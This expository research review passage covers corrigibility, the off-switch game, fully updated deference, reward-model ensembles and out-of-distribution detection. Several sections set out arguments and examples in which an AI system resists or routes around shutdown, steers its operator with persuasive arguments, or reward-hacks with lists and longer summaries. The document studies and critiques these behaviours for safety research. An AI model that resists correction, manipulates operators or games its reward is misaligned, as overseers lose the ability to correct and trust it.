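Information gain does not fully solve Soares's problem, because it doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose a system is evenly divided on whether happy-looking figures need brains, and on whether a breeze makes an outcome one point better or worse. A reliable answer to either question provides one bit. The system can manufacture animatronics, which are worth 1,000 if brains don't matter and −1,000 if they do, or it can help people, which is worth 100 either way.

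Without asking, the system helps people and expects 100. If it first asks about brains, it expects 550, the average of 1,000 and 100. An answer about the breeze would not improve the decision, because the breeze cannot change which plan is better. Ranking questions by how much their answers should improve the decision therefore puts brains first. The tests by Mindermann and colleagues could not reveal this difference, because they drew every weight from the same range.

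This ranking still depends on the system's own probabilities. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance that brains matter, the question is worth about a thousandth of a point, and the system will not ask it if the penalty for asking is larger. The system could correct this by using a model of human concerns to set the initial probabilities and stakes, while leaving the answer to a person. Soares thought a knowledgeable system might already have the data for such a model, and also suggested studying how people learn concepts from very few examples.

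The system could also use such a model to steer its operator towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, even through the questions it asks. Soares gives the example of a very capable system that finds an extremely persuasive moral argument and asks its operator whether the argument is valid. If it is invalid, hearing it may still lead the operator to give the wrong label. The system would have to choose questions for what the answers reveal, and gain nothing from changing those answers.

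### The off-switch game

A robot that asks questions when it expects the answers to help may, by the same reasoning, have a motive to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility, meaning how good an outcome is for her, but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass her control, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. Acting gives her an unknown utility U, and switching off gives her 0.

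*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that any utility from −40 to 60 is equally likely, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes the hotel instead, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will like it and approve, with an average utility of 30. Otherwise she refuses, which gives 0. Proposing it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from avoiding the bookings she would have disliked.

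Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it thinks U is probably positive. For example, if Rob's range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5.

Waiting is useful only if the person's choice depends on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth no more than the better of acting and switching off. If the robot is certain of U, it has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

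Neth points out that even a sensible person's answer can reach the robot incorrectly, for example over a noisy voice connection. If Rob thinks that any utility from −40 to 60 is possible, waiting is better than booking unless more than about 31 percent of answers are wrong. With a range of −10 to 90, booking becomes better when just over 1 percent of answers are wrong. The robot therefore has the least reason to defer when it is confident, even if its confidence is mistaken.

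Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Neth also objects that a robot may not value learning at all. The usual proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic robot should allow for errors in its own updating, and may then have reason to refuse information. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also lead an agent to avoid information. Designers who want both pessimism and deference therefore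 have to check that their chosen rule provides both.

Later models change other parts of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the original results again for robots that learn preferences with real machine-learning models. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the person have different information, and the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational, for example because she is about to stop a good action without knowing a fact that the robot knows. Giving her more information can sometimes make the robot defer less.

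### When the robot has the wrong prior

The most damaging assumption is that the robot's uncertainty covers the mistake it has actually made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only she knows which.

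In 10 percent of games, a programming error reverses a sign, and the faulty robot believes that the two possible values are 2 and 54. It is uncertain, as the theory recommends, but the risky action looks better under either value, so nothing the person says can change its choice. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5 percent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person expects to lose overall, whatever instructions she gives.

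An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore makes no difference, because the robot values stopping at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the losses return.

Carey also tries rewarding the robot for stopping. With a large reward, even a robot without the fault shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward only matches what the robot expects to lose by stopping, any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it. He concludes that a stop command should depend on one small, verified component, not on the whole prior and reward function being correct.

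The original theorem remains true because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. But if the designers could be sure of that, they would have much less need for an off switch. The assumption is also hard to meet when the robot learns from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than in any standard model. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward is wrong.

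### Fully updated deference

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to learn from people, but not necessarily a reason to obey them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the argument with a system that considers three utility functions equally likely. When the system starts to act on the first and sees its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

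Suppose a compromise between the two reward functions would achieve 50 points under either, while people left to themselves would achieve 60 under whichever is correct. If these were the only options, the system should let people switch it off. But it could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function itself. If this would achieve 90 points, the system prefers it to shutting down. The system can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it learns which function is correct.

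Making the system believe that it cannot learn from people does not help. It defers to people only because it expects their actions to reflect the correct reward function, and if they do, it can learn from them. If no evidence could show which reward function is correct, the system acts on the average of the possible functions, as though that were a fixed goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They noted that a robot with other sources might have a motive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

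If the system's final view of human values is correct, its resistance does little harm, but it may learn everything it can and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a newsletter article that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, gives the example of a system that is wrongly sure people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns their favourite colour, it has nothing left to ask.

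Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the system would gradually converge on what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission as it did so. If it ended up with a goal that was only slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, far more than they could achieve alone. He also questioned whether the system could just keep observing. Unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless, people might want to stop that too, so the system would have a reason to ask about it.

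Yudkowsky answered that the system stops asking once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule people currently know how to state, its average estimate would by then be far from human values. A rule that did reach the right values would produce a good system, but people still couldn't switch it off.

According to the newsletter, the crux is whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives Yudkowsky some support, because it shows that a system cannot separate people's values from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone, however much it observes. But Russell's position requires the remaining error to be small once designers add reasonable assumptions about people, and the result doesn't rule that out.

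*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly limits the case for deference to agents that have well-founded uncertainty about their goal and correctly model people as its source, which excludes agents that treat the goal as settled. It also cites work by Milli and colleagues in which a robot with a good model of an imperfect person serves her better by sometimes departing from her literal instructions. However, the person may be unable to tell from the robot's disobedience whether its model of her is good.

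For less capable systems, which cannot disable their off switches or learn everything about their users, the immediate question is whether the prior includes the relevant reward functions. The Lavaland robot went round the lava because some of the reward functions it considered penalised lava. If none of them had, it would have had no reason to avoid the lava or ask about it.

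## Using disagreement between neural networks as a warning

The Lavaland robot could keep many possible reward functions because each was a short list of weights. A neural reward model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can list all the settings that fit the feedback. Developers therefore train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same feedback and treat them as a sample of the settings that fit it. If the networks give an answer very different scores, the feedback may be insufficient to determine how good that answer is.

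A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, but an ensemble keeps only a few. So even if five networks agree, a sixth that fits the feedback equally well might disagree.

### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

Two networks trained in exactly the same way would be identical, so developers have to vary something. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made several copies of one pretrained language model and gave each copy a new final layer with random starting values. They then trained every copy on human comparisons, and for each copy they either left out or double-counted each comparison, with equal probability. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave every network the same data and changed only the random seed, which set the final layer's starting values and the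 order of the examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models with different seeds, which takes more compute but meant that the models differed before they received any feedback.

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the members' scores. Suppose five members each give an ordinary answer a score of 2, but give an odd answer scores of 7, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

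| Rule | Ordinary answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.4 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2 | −0.32 |

The combined score then replaces a single reward model's score in reinforcement learning or in choosing the best of several answers. The odd answer ranks higher under the mean, because one member rates it so highly, while the ordinary answer ranks higher under the minimum and the variance penalty. Using the minimum prevents an answer from being overrated as long as at least one member does not overrate it. However, if the score of 7 is correct, the minimum and the variance penalty lead the system to reject an excellent answer.

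Scores from different members are not automatically comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one member could add 10 points to every answer to a prompt and still fit the data equally well. The spread would then be large even if the members agreed on which answer was better and by how much. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

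### Errors that the members share

Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between members. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. We can think of each error as a shared part with variance 0.8 plus a private part with variance 0.2. The shared part moves all the scores together, so the expected variance between members is only 0.2. Averaging five members reduces the variance of the private part to 0.2/5 = 0.04 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the error of the average still has variance 0.84.

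Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the general formula for J members with error variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.8, adding members cannot bring the variance of the average below 0.8. Five such members are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A developer who wrongly assumed independent errors would divide the observed spread of 0.2 by five and estimate the variance of the average at 0.04, which is 21 times too small.

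If the errors were independent, the expected spread would be 1 and the average's error would have variance 0.2. The ensemble with five times as much disagreement would therefore be much more accurate. Low disagreement may just mean that the members are too similar.

Searching for high scores makes the remaining error more harmful. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of 32 answers, the errors are normally distributed, and the ensemble members have no constant bias. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality on average. Their bound is 2.6 points for a single member, 2.4 for the average of five correlated members, and 1.2 for the average of five independent ones.

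They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error that depends on the answer. For example, if every member gives an extra point to answers formatted as lists, lists may really be worth a point more, or every member may be overrating them. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as human labels or an exact check of the answer. A stronger reward model is only a partial substitute, because independent noise in its scores looks like an error that all the members share. Two references with independent errors would solve this problem, but it is hard to show that their errors are independent.

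*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policies trained on ensembles. If the members are unbiased, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one the true reward would produce, but if they share a bias, the policy approaches the one the biased reward would produce.

### The first experiments with language models

Gleave and Irving tried using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. They used a dataset of human comparisons between summaries and let the system request up to 4,096 labels. For each request, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one that seemed most informative. One method chose the comparison with the largest variance between members' predictions. Another picked a member at random and used its highest predicted reward to choose. Neither method did significantly better than choosing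 comparisons at random.

To find out why, they trained one model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the true probabilities in a second experiment. This let them measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between the spread of the members' predictions and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so the spread explained at most about 13 percent of the variation in error.

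Yet the ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated. When it gave one summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time. A probability near one half may mean that people are divided about two similar summaries, which more labels would not change, or it may reflect missing evidence, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Calibration does not distinguish the two, and disagreement among the ensemble's members did so only weakly.

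Gleave and Irving suspected that the networks were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In earlier work without a shared pretrained model, a similar method had improved learning in about three quarters of a set of simulated control tasks and Atari games. But Gleave and Irving tested only summarisation, and their system could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, not write a new pair to distinguish between two hypotheses. Random sampling may also have been unusually hard to beat.

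Coste and colleagues got much better results when they used ensembles to make training more cautious. They used a large reward model instead of a person to label pairs of answers. They then trained five smaller reward models on these labels and selected answers using the five models' combined scores. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

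Choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers with the minimum or the variance penalty never led to the usual decline in true reward. The mean also avoided the decline when the labels were correct, but not when some were reversed. Final performance was up to about 30 percent better than with a single reward model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75 percent better when some labels were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

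Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretrained language models. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on data like their training data. But when two reward models from different pretrained models scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. Accuracy on familiar data therefore did not determine how the reward models would behave once a policy searched for high scores.

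A larger reward model judged summaries of Reddit posts against the starting model's. Summaries produced using the largest ensembles of separately pretrained reward models won 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that shared a pretrained model and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Using the lowest score in the ensemble generally did worse than the other rules for combining scores.

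The ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. In one task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong. The ensemble members gave high scores to all these changes, so their disagreement was not a useful warning.

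These findings differ partly because Coste and colleagues measured success with the same large model that had provided the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their models on real human preferences, and they looked for specific bad habits as well as measuring average scores. They also found that a language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than a large reward model trained on that data. An evaluator trained on the same feedback may share the errors it is supposed to detect.

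### Reward uncertainty in 2026

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules for combining scores are approximations or extreme cases of one formula. Their reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. An imaginary adversary may make the distribution worse but pays a penalty for each change, with strength β. The resulting score for K equally likely rewards rᵢ is

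−β × log((1/K) × Σ e^(−rᵢ/β))

A very large β penalises changes so heavily that the adversary makes almost none, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance of the rewards.

For the odd answer in the earlier example, with β at 1, the formula gives about 1.39. The corresponding variance penalty gives −0.32, which is lower than any member's score. The members' scores are far from normally distributed, and the surprisingly high score of 7 raises the variance, which lowers the penalised result. The full formula reduces the influence of that score without pushing the result below the lowest member's score.

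Hahami and colleagues recommend setting β to the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which removes the need to tune a separate variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, a small penalty of 0.01 worked for Coste and colleagues. At that value the recommended rule would subtract 50 times the variance, whereas Coste and colleagues found 0.5 times the variance best when choosing among sampled answers. The two settings are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough that developers should test the recommendation before relying on it. Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and they also note that five members give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71 percent.

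In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a single reward model, which takes less computation than an ensemble. The model predicts several quantiles, such as the value that 10 percent of rewards for similar answers would fall below. They use these quantiles to construct an interval for each answer, and adjust the intervals on held-out data until they contain the true reward about 90 percent of the time. A wide interval indicates an unreliable score.

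Their example involves a training method that scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. A user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average to 9. Training would then discourage the good answer and strongly encourage the long one. Pan and colleagues instead multiply each answer's influence on training by

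real variance in reward / (real variance in reward + variance due to uncertainty)

If the real variance is 4, an answer with an uncertainty variance of 1 keeps 80 percent of its influence, while one with an uncertainty variance of 36 keeps 10 percent. An uncertain answer therefore has little effect on training whether its score is high or low. Pessimism instead lowers the score of an uncertain answer.

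On the half of the answers that each method rated most certain, the paper's model explained 54, 79 and 99 percent of the variance in reward on three datasets, compared with 40, 63 and 88 percent for an ordinary ensemble. Each method made its own predictions and selected its own half of the answers, so part of the advantage may come from better predictions rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

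The paper's abstract also claims less reward hacking, but the reported experiments measure only predictions on fixed datasets. The intervals are also an imperfect sign of inexperience, because quantiles describe how much rewards vary between similar answers. An interval can therefore be wide because annotators disagree, even when there is plenty of evidence. The guarantee that the intervals contain the true reward assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out data, but training the policy changes the distribution of new answers.

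Afrin and Shihab tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining scores help in practice. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions, then checked the choices against the exact answers. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty led to a correct choice on 13 questions each, and using the plain mean led to 12. No rule was reliably better than the mean, although using five models was slightly better than using one. The test was not very sensitive, because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3 percent of the time, and most questions had no correct answer among the 32.

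This null result is compatible with the gains Coste and colleagues found from pessimism. They searched through up to 12,500 answers, which gave a policy many more chances to exploit a single faulty member. The results suggest that the best rule depends on how hard the system searches and on which errors the members share.

### Can caution increase reward hacking?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained three versions of a language model on a fixed set of comparisons, each with a different penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. They then trained each version further, using the average score of three reward models as the reward, and measured real performance on school mathematics questions. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking was 31.1 for the least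 conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Disagreement between the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from only three settings and one family of models. The measure of damage counts only the periods when the reward models' scores had grown more, relative to their starting value, than real performance had. For most of the training the opposite was true, and for the least conservative version the gap reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting score close to zero. The researchers also used the same setting to scale a penalty in the second stage, so they did not vary the conservatism of the first stage alone.

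They attribute this to conservative training narrowing the range of answers, which the second stage of training then exploits. But the model's outputs were nearly equally varied in all three versions before that stage, and the paper's appendix derives that a stronger penalty gives more variety, not less. The result is worth testing again, but it is not a good reason to prefer less conservative training.

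Sahoo and colleagues also studied a different kind of caution from taking the minimum score or penalising variance. They changed how closely a model stayed to its earlier behaviour, then trained it on a plain average of reward scores. They did not test whether lowering the scores of answers the networks disagreed on would have prevented the hacking.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents a cautious training method called PEPO. It trains several copies of a language model directly on separate parts of the comparison data, without a reward model, and then favours answers to which every copy assigns a reasonably high probability. The share of answers judged better than the starting model's rose and then fell with ordinary training, but rose and stayed stable with PEPO. PEPO's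 best result was 76.1 percent with a Llama model and 87.2 percent with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 percent for the better of two rival methods.

Barla and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a finite list of possible prompts and answers. How far PEPO falls short of a better policy depends on how well the data cover that policy's answers, so the data need not cover every possible answer. However, the theorem requires many more copies than the experiments used. With 100 prompts, 10 possible answers to each and a 5 percent chance of failure, it requires 43 copies, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three. Adding more copies eventually made the results worse, because each had less data to learn from. The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If annotators share a bias, every copy learns it, even when each is trained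 on a separate part of the labels.

### Making networks disagree on purpose

Networks trained with different seeds often learn the same shortcut because it is the easiest rule that fits the data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it. A classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the disease, and then do badly on untreated patients. Adding more classifiers would not help if they all learned to detect drains.

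The DivDis method trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled data but differ on unlabelled data from the new setting. Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the new pictures show both animals on both backgrounds. One classifier could classify pictures by the animal and another by the background. Both would fit the training pictures perfectly but would disagree about a cow on sand.

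The classifiers share most of a network but have separate final layers, or heads. Training has three aims:

- Each head has to predict the labels on the old data.
- The heads' predictions on the new data should be statistically independent.
- Each head should use the possible labels in roughly the expected proportions.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not ensure that the heads rely on different features. One head could label every new picture by its background and another could give the opposite label, so they would disagree on every picture while relying on the same feature. Making the heads' predictions independent rules this out, because in this case each head's prediction reveals the other's. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new pictures, an animal classifier and a background classifier are independent and disagree on half the pictures.

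A person then labels the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on those labels. In the example, one label for a cow on sand would be enough. In experiments where the shortcut fitted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that adjusted an existing classifier using 128 labels. Lee and colleagues also suggest showing a person which parts of the old pictures each head relies on, so the person could choose a head without labelling any new pictures.

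*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a similar method, D-BAT, which trains classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on data from outside it. The paper warns that badly chosen new data can introduce another shortcut. For example, if every new picture has a watermark, a second classifier could still use the background but reverse its answer whenever it detects the watermark. It would then disagree with the first classifier on every new picture without having learned anything about animals. DivDis requires its heads to be independent, which rules out this case but not every irrelevant difference between them.

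Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun, in which the original agent had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. After the usual training, their algorithm, ACE, collected images without rewards from 50 levels with the coin in random places. It used these images to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

The researchers tested two ways of using the two reward functions. One agent maximised their average and got the coin in 65.42 percent of new levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, one that each reward function scored highly, and chose the image that showed the intended goal. After further training with the reward function that matched the chosen image, this agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. In one level where the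 standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, this agent jumped straight to the coin.

This directly demonstrates that a system can represent two goals that fit its feedback and use one answer from a person to choose between them. But the evidence comes from a single game, and ACE is proprietary, so others will find it hard to establish why it worked.

Both DivDis and ACE also need data from the new setting before they can find the relevant disagreement. A hospital may have thousands of unlabelled X-rays from the patients it wants to diagnose. But a robot that meets lava for the first time has no such data, and the robot could be destroyed while collecting it. In CoinRun, an agent could safely explore 50 levels because dying only ended the level.

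### Lowering a score and asking a person

Pessimistic scoring and asking a person can start from the same disagreement, but they do different things with it. Suppose a system considers two reward functions and has to choose one of two actions:

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −100 |
| B | −100 | 5 |

The minimum is −100 for both actions, so a pessimistic system has no good way to choose between them. If the system can wait for a person to say which reward function is correct, it can get 5 for certain. Pessimism works well when one option, such as going round the lava, is tolerable under every reward function. Without such an option, the system needs information that lowering the scores cannot provide.

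In most of the experiments with language models, the ensemble also affects only training. It discourages the policy from producing answers that the reward models score very differently, but developers may then release the policy without the reward models, which leaves no ensemble to check for disagreement on unfamiliar requests. To use disagreement as a warning after release, developers would have to keep the ensemble running and decide how much disagreement should trigger a question.

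PEPO provides one possible trigger because it uses its copies whenever it answers. In its exact version, one copy proposes an answer, and the method accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other copies are to give it. Suppose there are two copies and two possible answers, and ignore a correction factor. If the copies give the first answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the method needs about 1.1 attempts on average. If they give it 0.95 and 0.05, it needs about 10. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could respond "I do not know" after too many failed attempts, but they did not test this.

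Any such trigger works only if the copies disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but tend to underestimate it far from the training data. Training can move a policy towards answers on which all the reward models make the same mistake, and the system would then neither lower the score nor ask. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend looking for methods that directly represent how far new answers are from the preference data.

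## Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is

A system can decide when to ask a person for help without working out which goals fit its feedback. It can compute a score that tends to rise in situations unlike those in training, or a confidence measure that tends to fall in them, and ask whenever the value crosses a threshold. Designers can add many of these measures to a trained network without retraining it.

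### Confidence, distance and thresholds

The simplest scores use the probabilities that a network already gives to its possible actions or labels. One common rule asks for help when the highest probability is low. Another uses entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Suppose an agent has four possible actions and gives the most likely one a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit if one other action has the remaining 0.5, and about 1.8 bits if the other three share it equally. Some rules instead use the logits, the raw numbers that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the highest logit can fall even when the highest probability does not.

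An agent can have low confidence even in a familiar situation. If it can pass a monster safely on either side, for example, it may give each route a probability of one half, however often it has practised.

Distance scores compare a new input with the training data, usually by using features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an input. A detector may measure how far the new features are from those of the nearest training examples, or from the average features of each class. The Mahalanobis distance also adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction, so a difference of 10 counts for less in a direction where training examples often differ by 20 than in one where they rarely differ by more than 1.

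Deep SVDD learns a boundary around normal data by training a network to map the training observations into as small a sphere as possible. The network then maps each new observation to a point, and the observation's score is that point's distance from the centre of the sphere. The method needs no examples of abnormal observations.

Designers can set the threshold for any of these scores by running the agent in its training environment and recording the score at every step. If the highest probability was below 0.6 on 20 percent of those steps, 0.6 is the 20th percentile, and an agent that asks below that threshold would do so on about a fifth of familiar steps. For a score that rises with unfamiliarity, the designers would use the 80th percentile and have the agent ask above it. The percentile determines how often the agent asks in familiar situations, but not what share of unfamiliar ones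 it will detect.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested these scores on the kind of CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They put the weak agent in levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its score crossed the threshold, the expert chose the action for that step, but the weak agent did not learn from this help.

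The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 random seeds, which determine the levels, and compared methods that asked questions on the same share of steps. They did not reduce the reward when a method asked a question, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications.

They first tried five rules based on the agent's action probabilities: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the chosen action, the logit of the chosen action, and the entropy. All five did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

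However, at a given threshold, the agent asked on almost the same percentage of steps in the new levels as in training. So overall, it was about as confident when the coin was in an unfamiliar place as it had been in training.

The agent asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed. By the time it reached the wall, it had usually made its mistake. In a game this wastes a question, but after an irreversible action a late question may be useless.

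The researchers next tried Deep SVDD, hoping it would give a misplaced coin a high score. One version used the raw image, and the other used features from the layer just before the agent's output. Both did better than the rules based on action probabilities, though the raw-image version only barely. A coin covers few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters, which may explain why its position had little effect on the score.

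Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the action-based rules and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because the agent then asks throughout a level, including before it reaches the coin. If the agent asks at random on a tenth of all steps and spends ten steps near the coin, it has a 65 percent chance of asking at least once while there. With the version of Deep SVDD that used the agent's features, the agent also asked throughout the level, but they found no correlation between its questions and the appearance of the coin.

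Handing some steps to a competent expert should help even if the unfamiliarity score used to choose those steps carries no information. Doing better than an agent that never asks is therefore weak evidence for the score. To show that the score detects anything useful, researchers need to compare it with asking at random times, equally often.

### Why the coin went undetected

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the new levels to choose, at each step, between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. They are not practical solutions, since designers rarely have the new environment to train on.

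| What the comparison policy saw | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw raw images learned to ask for help when the coin appeared, while the one that saw the weak agent's features learned to ask near ledges. Many coins in the training levels lay on ledges, so an expert's help with the jump there often led to the coin. The second policy could therefore do well without any information about where the coin was.

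Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features probably did not represent the coin. Going right had been enough in training, so the agent did not have to learn to distinguish a coin from the scenery. If two situations produce the same features, any score calculated from those features is the same for both, and no threshold can separate them. The evidence concerns the last layer before the output, so earlier layers may still have contained some information about the coin.

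Image classifiers can have the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy. When they showed it dogs, its features for them overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because training had never required it to tell the two apart. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives.

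What a network has learned to rely on can affect detection even when its features contain some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag pictures with ink on them. The Mahalanobis score did 31.5 percent better on red ink, which resembles a lesion, than on black ink, even though black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by nine percentage points. Across 40 detection methods and seven benchmarks, most methods did worse when the unfamiliar object looked unlike the part of the image that the classifier relied on.

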